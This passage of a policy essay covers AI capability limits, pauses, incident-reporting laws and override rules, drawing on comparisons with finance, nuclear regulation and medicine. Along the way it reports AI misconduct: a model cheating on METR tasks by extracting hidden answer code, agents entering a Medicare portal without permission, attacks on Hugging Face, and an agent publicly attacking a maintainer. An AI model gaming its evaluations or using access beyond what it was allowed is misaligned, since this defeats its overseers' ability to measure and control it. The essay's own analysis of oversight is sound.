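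The same method would suit the invented company from the opening section, whose model solved 64 per cent of 200 hacking exercises against a limit of 60 per cent. A model whose true success rate was exactly 60 per cent would score 71 or more on about one set of exercises in 1,000. The company could therefore pause automatically at 71 per cent. Between 60 and 71, it could presume a breach but let the evaluation team try to show that the score was due to chance.

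### China's four-day circuit breaker

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far so that traders have time to think. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, all share trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7 per cent, trading would stop for the rest of the day.

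The market hit both levels on the first day. The CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 1.13 p.m. Prices dropped again as soon as trading resumed, and the exchanges closed early. On 7 January, the market fell so fast that it closed for the day after only 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The authorities suspended the rule that evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12 per cent in Shanghai and 15 per cent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

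Many observers blamed a *magnet effect*. A trader who expects a halt when prices have fallen 5 per cent has a reason to sell at 4 per cent, and when enough traders do this, their selling causes the halt. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market fully, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry. Fortune (2016) reported that analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together.

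The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts did not calm the market, slowed the adjustment of prices to new information and added to volatility. Other economists found no sign that reaching the first level made the second more likely. China's securities regulator said the breaker had done more harm than good but wasn't the main reason for the slump.

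Traders also had reason to sell that week, before large shareholders were allowed to. After a crash in 2015, the government had banned shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a company from selling, and the ban was due to end on 8 January. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), some analysts expected these owners to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Trading was halted on only two days, so economists will probably never completely separate this cause from the magnet effect. The magnet effect is most plausible for the minutes after the first halt, when the next limit was close.

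A single AI developer can't start a rush on its own, but a version of the magnet effect could arise if an industry-wide indicator triggered a pause for every company. Each developer would have a reason to start its largest training run just before the indicator reached the limit. A small gap between the warning level and the pause would make this worse, because companies would have to start quickly or miss their chance. Regulators could reduce the incentive by applying the pause to runs already under way.

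### How noisy AI measurements are

METR's *time horizon* is among the most widely cited measures of AI ability. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimates became much less certain as models became too capable for the tasks. The range in the table is METR's 95 per cent interval, roughly the values consistent with the data.

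| Model | Estimate | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 877 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | – |

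The first row comes from METR's report on that model and the second from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The test contains few very long tasks (five of 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder), and METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them.

The results for Sol depend mostly on how METR scores cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's result is 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If a company had set a limit of 16 hours, Sol would pass under that rule but breach the limit under either of the other two scoring rules. METR considered none of the three results robust, so people had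 to make the final judgment. They used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

Counting cheating as failure can also make a model look less capable because it cheats more. A developer with a limit on time horizons should probably track the cheating rate as a separate indicator, since it measures a failure of control that the capability score can hide.

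Longer tests help with part of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's updated measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that need judgment, and models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. A limit on benchmark scores could therefore cause false alarms about what models can do at work.

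Other evidence suggests that a limit may already have been passed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra judged that the threshold had been crossed. Because the estimate is about equal to the limit, there is roughly an even chance that the true value is above it. Under the rule for pauses, that is enough to act unless the losses from pausing exceed half the harm the pause would prevent.

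A developer with such wide ranges has to decide which number triggers the response. If it treats a 95 per cent range as a probability and acts when the top of the range passes the limit, it acts whenever there is more than a 2.5 per cent chance that the true value is too high. That makes sense if a pause does 2.5 per cent as much harm as it would prevent. If it waits for the bottom of the range to pass the limit, it needs to be 97.5 per cent sure, which makes sense only if a pause does nearly as much harm as it would prevent. Waiting for that much certainty is hard to justify for any danger that could kill people.

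### What pauses and monitoring cost

OpenAI has given the clearest figure for how much computing safety monitoring uses. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference, or running of models, that the company monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The share of OpenAI's total computing must be smaller than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin described. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who attributed the extra computing to internal research.

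Developers can reduce the disruption from false alarms by checking in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters for harmful conversations with a chatbot. A filter that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, the first filter can flag more exchanges without blocking ordinary users. The design was about as hard to defeat as the single filter it replaced, and used 5.4 times less extra computing. OpenAI's monitoring is similar, with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token and automated investigators that follow up.

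The cost of pauses is harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount, and Anthropic has described the cost of its delays mainly in terms of its lead over competitors. Outsiders therefore can't work out *C* / *H* for either company. A needless pause still has some value, because staff can use the time to fix other weaknesses, as OpenAI's did in August.

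### Matching the response to the trigger

A trigger that often gives false alarms suits a response that is cheap and easy for managers to reverse. The costs below are invented, and the break-even probabilities assume that each response prevents $500 million of harm.

| Response | Cost | Lowest chance of danger that justifies it | After one breach, at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one research job for a day | $50,000 | 0.01% | Act at once |
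| Hold a release for three days and retest | $5 million | 1% | Act at once |
| Delay a release by two weeks | $50 million | 10% | Worthwhile, but retesting first may be cheaper |
| Stop all frontier training for two months | $250 million | 50% | Retest first |

Retesting helps if the second test is independent and as accurate as the first. Of the 67 flagged models in the first example, the second test would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous ones and two or three of the 49 safe ones. A model flagged twice would have about an 87 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify even the two-month stop.

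But the second test also clears about two dangerous models, so whether to retest before a two-week delay depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. Delaying all 67 flagged releases immediately would cost $3.35 billion, at $50 million each. Holding each for three days and delaying only those that fail again would cost about $1.27 billion, plus the harm from the average of 1.8 dangerous models that the retest clears. The two policies cost the same when each dangerous model would do about $1.2 billion of damage. If the damage would be less than that, the company should retest before committing to the longer delay, and if it would be more, the company should start the full delay at the first breach and use later tests to decide when to end it. When the danger is a possible mass-casualty weapon, the company should not wait for confirmation unless the second test almost never misses.

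The company also has to decide in advance how many retests it will run. If it may test up to three times and accept any pass, a dangerous model has a 27 per cent chance of passing, compared with 10 per cent on a single test. The work should stay on hold during the retest, because otherwise the company has a reason to delay it.

A fast attack could be over before anyone had checked the alarm with a retest. Stopping one job does little harm, so the job should stop first, and staff should then decide whether it can restart. A single alert is a poor reason to halt a whole company's research for weeks, unless it reveals a fault that other jobs share. In that case their safeguards could all fail together, as both breakers did at Salem, and the company should stop every job that relies on them.

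## Telling the board and the regulator automatically

A company can also respond to a breach by notifying its board or regulator. This is the least disruptive response it can commit to in advance, because jobs keep running, launch dates don't change, and a false alarm takes up only a few hours of staff time.

The rule for pauses needs one change here, because a notice prevents harm only if the recipient acts on it. Suppose a notice costs $10,000 to prepare, the danger would do $500 million of damage, and the recipient of a true warning would prevent that damage one time in ten. The notice is worth sending if

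p × 0.1 × $500 million > $10,000,

which holds whenever the chance of danger, *p*, is above 0.02 per cent. A company can therefore send notices on evidence far too weak to justify a pause.

An automatic notice also brings the decision to someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed, provided the people who want to launch can't withhold the notice. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center didn't report their launch constraint on the Shuttle's boosters, although NASA's rules required them to. The recipient also needs the power to act and a reason to use it. JPMorgan's London traders kept buying after the bank told its chief executive and its regulator that they had breached their limits.

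### What a nuclear plant must phone in

Operators of US nuclear plants must phone the NRC about certain events within a set number of hours. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, section 50.72 of Title 10, lists them. The main ones are:

| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency, or departs from its technical specifications to protect the public |
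| Four hours | Operators start a shutdown that the technical specifications require; the protection system trips a running reactor; the owner plans a news release about a safety matter or tells another government agency |
| Eight hours | The plant or its safety barriers are seriously degraded; a fault could have disabled a safety function; the plant suffers a major loss of emergency communications |

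The plant from the earlier example, whose pump fails at 8 a.m. on a Monday, doesn't have to call that day, because the rule exempts the failure of a single component when duplicate equipment in the same system could do the job. If the pump is still broken on Thursday and operators begin the shutdown at 9 a.m., they must call by 1 p.m., even if they repair the pump before then.

Nobody at the plant has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to report. The repair deadline forces operators to start a shutdown, and starting it triggers the call. Operators are unlikely to miss that they have started one. AI developers could attach notices to their automatic stops in the same way, so that every stop Control Room makes on a serious alert also sends a message outside the research team.

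Operators who set a rule aside in an emergency must call the regulator within one hour, while those who follow the rule and shut down have four hours. An AI developer that copied this would report an override sooner than the breach itself.

The first call can be brief, but the plant must then report at once if conditions worsen, and must pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". A similar duty to report unexplained behavior would suit AI developers, whose models often do things that their staff can't explain.

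The owner later sends a full written report, due within 60 days of discovery under section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensee event report system*. The report must give the times, the cause of each failure if known, the consequences for safety, and the planned corrections. It must also mention any similar events the owner knows of at the same plant, which makes it harder to treat each recurrence as an isolated event. Separating the call from the report matters because a company that had to explain the cause in its first message would have a reason to wait until it knew the cause.

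The written report also covers time that the repair deadlines leave out. The 72 hours start when staff find the broken pump, even if it broke a week earlier. But the owner must report any condition that the technical specifications prohibited, so it would probably have to explain that week in writing. Both sections apply to events that happened up to three years before they were discovered.

### The duties on AI developers

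California and New York have both passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both define a *critical safety incident* as one of four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
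- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

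The EU's AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice specifies the deadlines. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
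| California, SB 53 | The calendar | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above | As above |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
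| New York, RAISE Act | The calendar | Summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | The same office | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks from passing the threshold, or from knowing that the model will | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
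| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | As above | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, graded by harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office | None of its own | Published July 2025 |

New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law but kept New York's much shorter reporting deadline.

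Both states require reports from every developer of a frontier model, but they can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of these companies.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Code of Practice sets different reporting deadlines for different incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signatories are also expected to provide updates while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days of its end. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's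 lawyers to delay it.

### Most of these duties wait for harm

The EU's compute notice is the only duty in the table triggered by an indicator's level. Training compute is a crude key risk indicator, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, without interpreting test results, so the notice can reach the Commission before the model exists. The notice's weakness is its low limit. Any model large enough to fall under the American laws has used at least ten times that much compute, so the Commission learns who is building large models but not which models are dangerous.

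Most of the other duties begin after someone is harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise both SB 53 and the EU Act for this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The only trigger they find in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm is the one for deceptive models, and it depends on the developer deciding that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The 24-hour notice doesn't add an earlier trigger, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

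SB 53 and the Code of Practice treat the theft of a model differently. Under SB 53, a developer whose weights are stolen has nothing to report until the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote a definition that also includes property damage, but it comes from the law's whistleblower chapter and doesn't govern the reporting duty. The Code of Practice counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory has five days to report it whether or not anyone is hurt. During those days the authorities might still be able to find the thieves or warn their likely targets.

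OpenAI's August finding about Astra would not have been an incident under SB 53 either, since nobody had been hurt. OpenAI announced the finding within a day, but the law would have allowed it to wait for the next quarterly summary. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would have counted as an incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes.

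SB 53 does cover changes to the limit, which earlier sections treated as suspicious. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the invented case, where the board raised the limit four days before the launch, the company could lawfully wait until almost four weeks after the launch to publish its reasons.

Legislators had reasons to prefer harm as the trigger. A court can establish a death or a billion dollars of damage more easily than a dangerous ability. If crossing a company's own limit triggered a notice, the company would also have a reason to set the limit higher or word it more vaguely. A regulator could avoid that by choosing both the test and the level. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue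 for the same treatment when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences.

### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline does little if the company chooses when the 72 hours start. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires listed companies to report a cyberattack to investors within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the attack, but the rule doesn't set a number of days for this.

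The SEC did this because a company rarely knows what an intruder took on the day it finds the intruder, and a hasty filing could mislead investors or tip off the attacker. But the people who judge whether the attack is material work for the company, whose share price would fall if the attack were disclosed.

The AI laws start their clocks at different points. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, which injures someone on day 0. An engineer finds odd entries in the logs on day 10. By day 14, the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on day 30 a committee formally decides that one has. The latest dates for a notice would be:

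| Starting point | Latest notice |
|---|---|
| New York: reasonable belief | Day 17 |
| California: discovery, if the engineer's find counts | Day 25 |
| New York: the company's determination | Day 33 |
| The SEC's approach: the company's own judgment, then four business days | Day 34 to 36 |
| California: discovery, if only the committee's decision counts | Day 45 |

New York's act refers to both a determination and a reasonable belief, but doesn't say which one starts the reporting period if they occur on different dates. The reference to reasonable belief would have little purpose if a company could always wait for its own committee to decide, so the more natural reading is that the period starts on the earlier date. California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", which leaves room for argument about whether a company can discover an incident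 before classifying the event as one.

All of these deadlines can start too late if nobody is looking for incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI discovered this in August, told the government in September and apologised in October. No deadline in the table would have started during the month or more between the access and the discovery.

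A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have moved the notice to the government up to 3 September at the latest, and a 15-day deadline to 15 September. But SB 53 probably set no deadline in this case, because improper access to a website isn't a critical safety incident under that law unless it leads to grave harm or involves a particular kind of deception. New York's law was not yet in force.

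Reports under SB 53 also go to a state emergency office, but the organisation that runs the affected system is best placed to fix the vulnerability. A developer's own rule could require it to notify the owner as soon as it discovers that its models have entered an outside system. Shortening the delay between access and discovery would require better monitoring, such as the kind OpenAI introduced in August.

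### Testing an escalation framework on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also propose criteria of their own for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor would work through eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, discard it.
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for instance because it is military? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if no harm has followed.
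4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at one of the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere? If so, send an alert.

Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation. An alert is a lesser response, in which countries share information or offer help.

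The researchers applied these questions to ten mostly real incidents, then varied the details to see when the answers changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. A Chinese-linked spying campaign that had used Anthropic's coding tool led to immediate escalation. A coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work led only to an alert.

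Their fourth question made the most difference. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image would rate about 2 or 3 out of 5, so a rule that assessed them separately would never escalate. The EU's law on digital resilience in finance requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, while SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident.

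Not all five escalations were clear-cut. Gomez and colleagues say that the Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users were escalated because their combined severity was high enough. But they also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the published scale, and that the scale has no method for combining categories. The assessors therefore had to use judgment at the step that was meant to determine whether to escalate.

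OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excludes this case at its first question because the AI didn't cause the attack. The case should still worry anyone designing a notification rule, because the company reportedly had a warning that the police lacked, and a duty to notify exists to pass on such warnings.

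Ten incidents chosen for their importance also can't show how often the questions would raise a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge the cases differently. To estimate the false alarm rate, someone would have to apply the questions to a few hundred routine incidents.

Gomez and colleagues' most useful proposal covers harms that never start or stop on a particular day. They suggest that developers measure the normal rate of such harm and report when it rises abnormally, as financial firms do with fraud losses. OpenAI, for example, has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A duty to report whenever such harm exists would apply every day and soon become meaningless. Tying the duty to an indicator's level would avoid this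 and cover harms that the current definitions miss. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.

### Notice to the board

SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell its board about a breach or a critical safety incident. The nearest provision covers staff who report dangers anonymously through an internal channel. The company must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report.

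A company can easily do more, as the largest US banks must, by fixing in advance who tells the board about a breach and when. The notice should go straight to the directors, as in the invented case. If it had to pass through the chief executive, she could hold it until she had a plan, and the directors would hear more about the plan than about the breach.

Directors answer to shareholders who want the launch, so they are not neutral. Sending the regulator the same notice on the same day helps, because directors who do nothing then know that someone outside the company has the same facts. It also protects them from a charge of concealment if they decide, for good reasons, to go ahead.

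Employees can still alert the authorities when the company sends no notice. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee without the report.

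### Burying the regulator

The main objection to compulsory notices is that a regulator who gets too many will stop reading them. Suppose developers reported every breach on any of 20 indicators, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Among the 1,000 models in the earlier example, about 630 safe ones would trigger a notice, along with nearly all of the 20 dangerous ones. Only 3 per cent of the notices would concern a dangerous model. Two-out-of-three voting on each indicator would cut the number of notices to about 150.

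Nuclear regulators have argued for decades about which events plants must report. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports on events "of little or no safety significance". In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to require immediate notice only for emergencies. In response, the NRC staff's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) recommended dropping six kinds of notice and keeping five. Plants would no longer have had to phone the NRC when safety equipment started up in response to a real signal, or when they found a fault that could have disabled a safety function.

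The expected saving was small, at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule for the agency and the industry together, or at most roughly $50,000 for each of the more than 90 operating reactors. The staff conceded that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, but expected routine inspections and the 60-day written reports to make up for the delay. One staff member formally objected that the work would fall on the NRC's resident inspectors stationed at the plants, and that the change went against the agency's commitment to openness. Another proposed keeping three of the six but giving plants more than eight hours to report. All six were still in the rule in July 2026.

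The staff's argument doesn't carry over well to AI. An agency with its own inspectors in every plant can do without some phone calls, but California's emergency office has nobody inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with might one day do a similar job, if they could report to the government.

Too many notices can also overwhelm investors. After the SEC's cyber rule took effect, several companies filed under the heading for material attacks before deciding whether theirs was material. In May 2024 the director of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies that wanted to report before deciding to use a different heading, so that investors could tell which attacks were material.

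AI regulators could sort notices in the same way. A breach on one indicator could go into a database that staff search for patterns, while a breach confirmed by a second test, or any override, could go to a duty officer by phone. Regulators can also avoid collecting duplicate reports. California may accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule instead of one made under its own, and New York may too, as long as it gets a copy.

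For now, the greater risk is probably that regulators hear too little. The NRC normally posts notices on its public website by the next business day, whereas SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The public will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in January 2027. If the first summary lists few incidents for a year in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and entered a Medicare portal, legislators will have good reason to widen the law's definition of an incident.

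## A default pause that can be overridden in writing

*Presumptive escalation* sits between a notice, which leaves the work running, and a fully automatic pause, which stops it even when everyone can see that the alarm is false. After a breach, the work stops at a set time, as the organisation decided beforehand, and nobody has to approve the pause. Only a named person can prevent or lift it, by signing a written override. At the invented company from the opening section, the chief executive was still undecided on the second Sunday, so under this rule the launch would have been off on Monday.

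Two companies could adopt this design and get opposite results, because the design has eight settings:

| Setting | What the company must settle in advance | What makes it weak |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Which work stops | Only a meeting happens automatically |
| Deadline | When the consequence starts, and when an override is possible | The clock starts when a manager reads the notice |
| Signatory | Who may override | The person responsible for the launch |
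| Agreement | Who must also sign | Someone who reports to the signatory |
| Reasons | What the record must contain | A menu of stock phrases |
| Expiry | When the consequence returns | No end date |
| Notice | Who learns of the override, and how soon | Only people who already support it |
| Repetition | What changes after a second or third override | Nothing |

US regulators work under a strict version of this approach. They must close a failing bank within 90 days unless they document a better course and the deposit insurer agrees. Doctors, judges and company directors have worked under looser versions for two decades or more.

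### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can usually override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46 to 96 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of the 7,098 drug interaction alerts they received in 2020, or 92 per cent.

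A high override rate doesn't prove that the doctors were careless. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors checked the overrides against guidelines and judged 29 to 100 per cent of them appropriate. In one study of intensive care, doctors overrode 93 of every 100 alerts about doses, and about 83 of those overrides were sound. In another, they overrode 78 of every 100 alerts about patients with weak kidneys, and only about 23 of those overrides were sound. The first set of alerts was mostly a nuisance, while the second should have changed many more prescriptions, even though its override rate was lower.

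The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, found that clinicians typed an explanation for only 18 of 496 overrides, although reviewers judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 38 per cent of roughly 4.2 million overrides. For another 43 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that somebody overrode the alert. Of the entries they typed, 68 per cent were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

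False alarms probably explain much of this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make overriding a habit, so clinicians also dismiss warnings that matter.

Doctors overrode a narrower alert less often. It appeared when they ordered a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37 per cent) between 2020 and 2024, and that the yearly rate never rose above 40 per cent. The hospitals and drugs differ from those in the other studies, so precision may not explain the whole gap in override rates.

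The same figures show that doctors rely heavily on past experience. They overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before, and only 4 per cent of other alerts. A patient's history is real evidence about that patient. But Mulloy gave a similar reason each time he waived the Shuttle's launch constraint, and an AI developer will often be able to say that its last model scored nearly as high and did no harm.

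### Sentencing guidelines

In US federal courts, judges use sentencing guidelines to calculate a range of prison terms from the crime and the offender's record. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory instead of mandatory in *United States v. Booker* on 12 January 2005, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Preliminary Quarterly Data Report* notes. Judges still calculate the range, but they may go outside it, recording why on a form. They have sentenced within the range less often since the decision.

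According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, 51.5 per cent of sentences fell within the range in fiscal year 2025, up from a low of 41.9 per cent in 2022. Excluding immigration cases, in which judges stayed within the range 70 per cent of the time, the 2025 figure is about 40 per cent.

In 2025, 44 per cent of sentences were below the range. Prosecutors, the party most likely to object to a short sentence, had proposed or agreed to well over half of these, for instance because the defendant had helped an investigation. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in about 19 per cent of cases.

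Judges could leave the range through a *departure*, which relies on a reason that the manual recognises, or a *variance*, which, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission defines it, cites no such reason. According to the National Law Review, judges had to give the parties notice before some departures, but the Supreme Court held that this duty didn't apply to variances. When judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in 2025, they used 11,349 variances and only 933 departures. The notice rule can't be the only cause of this gap, since a variance also allows a wider choice of reasons, but people tend to take the easier of two ways round a rule. If an AI developer has a demanding override form, it needs to make raising the limit, or ordering extra tests until one passes, at least as hard as completing the form.

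Practice also varies widely by place. Judges in western Texas stayed within the range in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent in northern California. Differences in the crimes explain part of this gap, but a national average would hide it whatever the cause. A company should therefore count overrides by signatory as well as in total.

### Comply or explain

Large companies listed in the UK must follow the provisions of a corporate governance code or explain why they don't. Nobody has to approve a departure, but shareholders are supposed to read the explanation and object if it is poor.

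Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked how this worked at 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004, using eight provisions and nearly 1,300 annual reports. Companies gave no explanation for 17 per cent of their departures from the provisions, an unconvincing explanation for about six in ten, and a genuine one for about two in ten.

An explanation counted as genuine in the study if it contained specific facts that a reader could check. The code asked each board to name a senior independent director. In 1998, for example, the company BBA explained that three non-executive directors had joined in the past year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing one. A year later, Reuters considered the appointment "unnecessary at present", which any company could have said in any year.

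Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, counted 537 breaches of the code and 438 explanations in 2004/5, and 253 breaches and 208 explanations in 2011/12. Breaches more than halved, but there were about 18 per cent fewer explanations than breaches in both periods. FM magazine's *Corporate governance improves slowly in the UK, research shows* reports a survey in which 73 companies had departed from the code two years running, and two-thirds of them had left their explanation unchanged.

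The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, has judged companies' explanations more favourably. In *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), it described perfunctory explanations as a minority, and FRC (2025) found explanations increasingly clear and specific. In *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), however, it called their quality inconsistent and reported that 39 of 100 sampled companies had departed from the code, up from 25. One year's rise may not mean much, since the longer-term share is about a third, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026).

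Shareholders seem to have paid little attention to the explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that shares in companies that gave poor explanations, or none, returned about 5 percentage points less a year than shares in all the others. The gap exceeded 12 points after they allowed for company size and valuation, though they did not allow for share-price momentum. A poor explanation seems to have been a sign of a badly run company, which most investors missed.

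Morrison, a supermarket chain, departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently tolerated this while profits were good. Morrison issued its first profit warning in July 2004, after buying a rival, and appointed its first non-executive director the following March.

### What keeps overrides rare

The false-alarm rate matters most. If most breaches are false alarms, people will rightly override most of them. They will then be in the habit of overriding when a real breach occurs, and requiring signatures won't fully undo that habit. A company whose staff override most breaches of a limit should first check whether the test is accurate.

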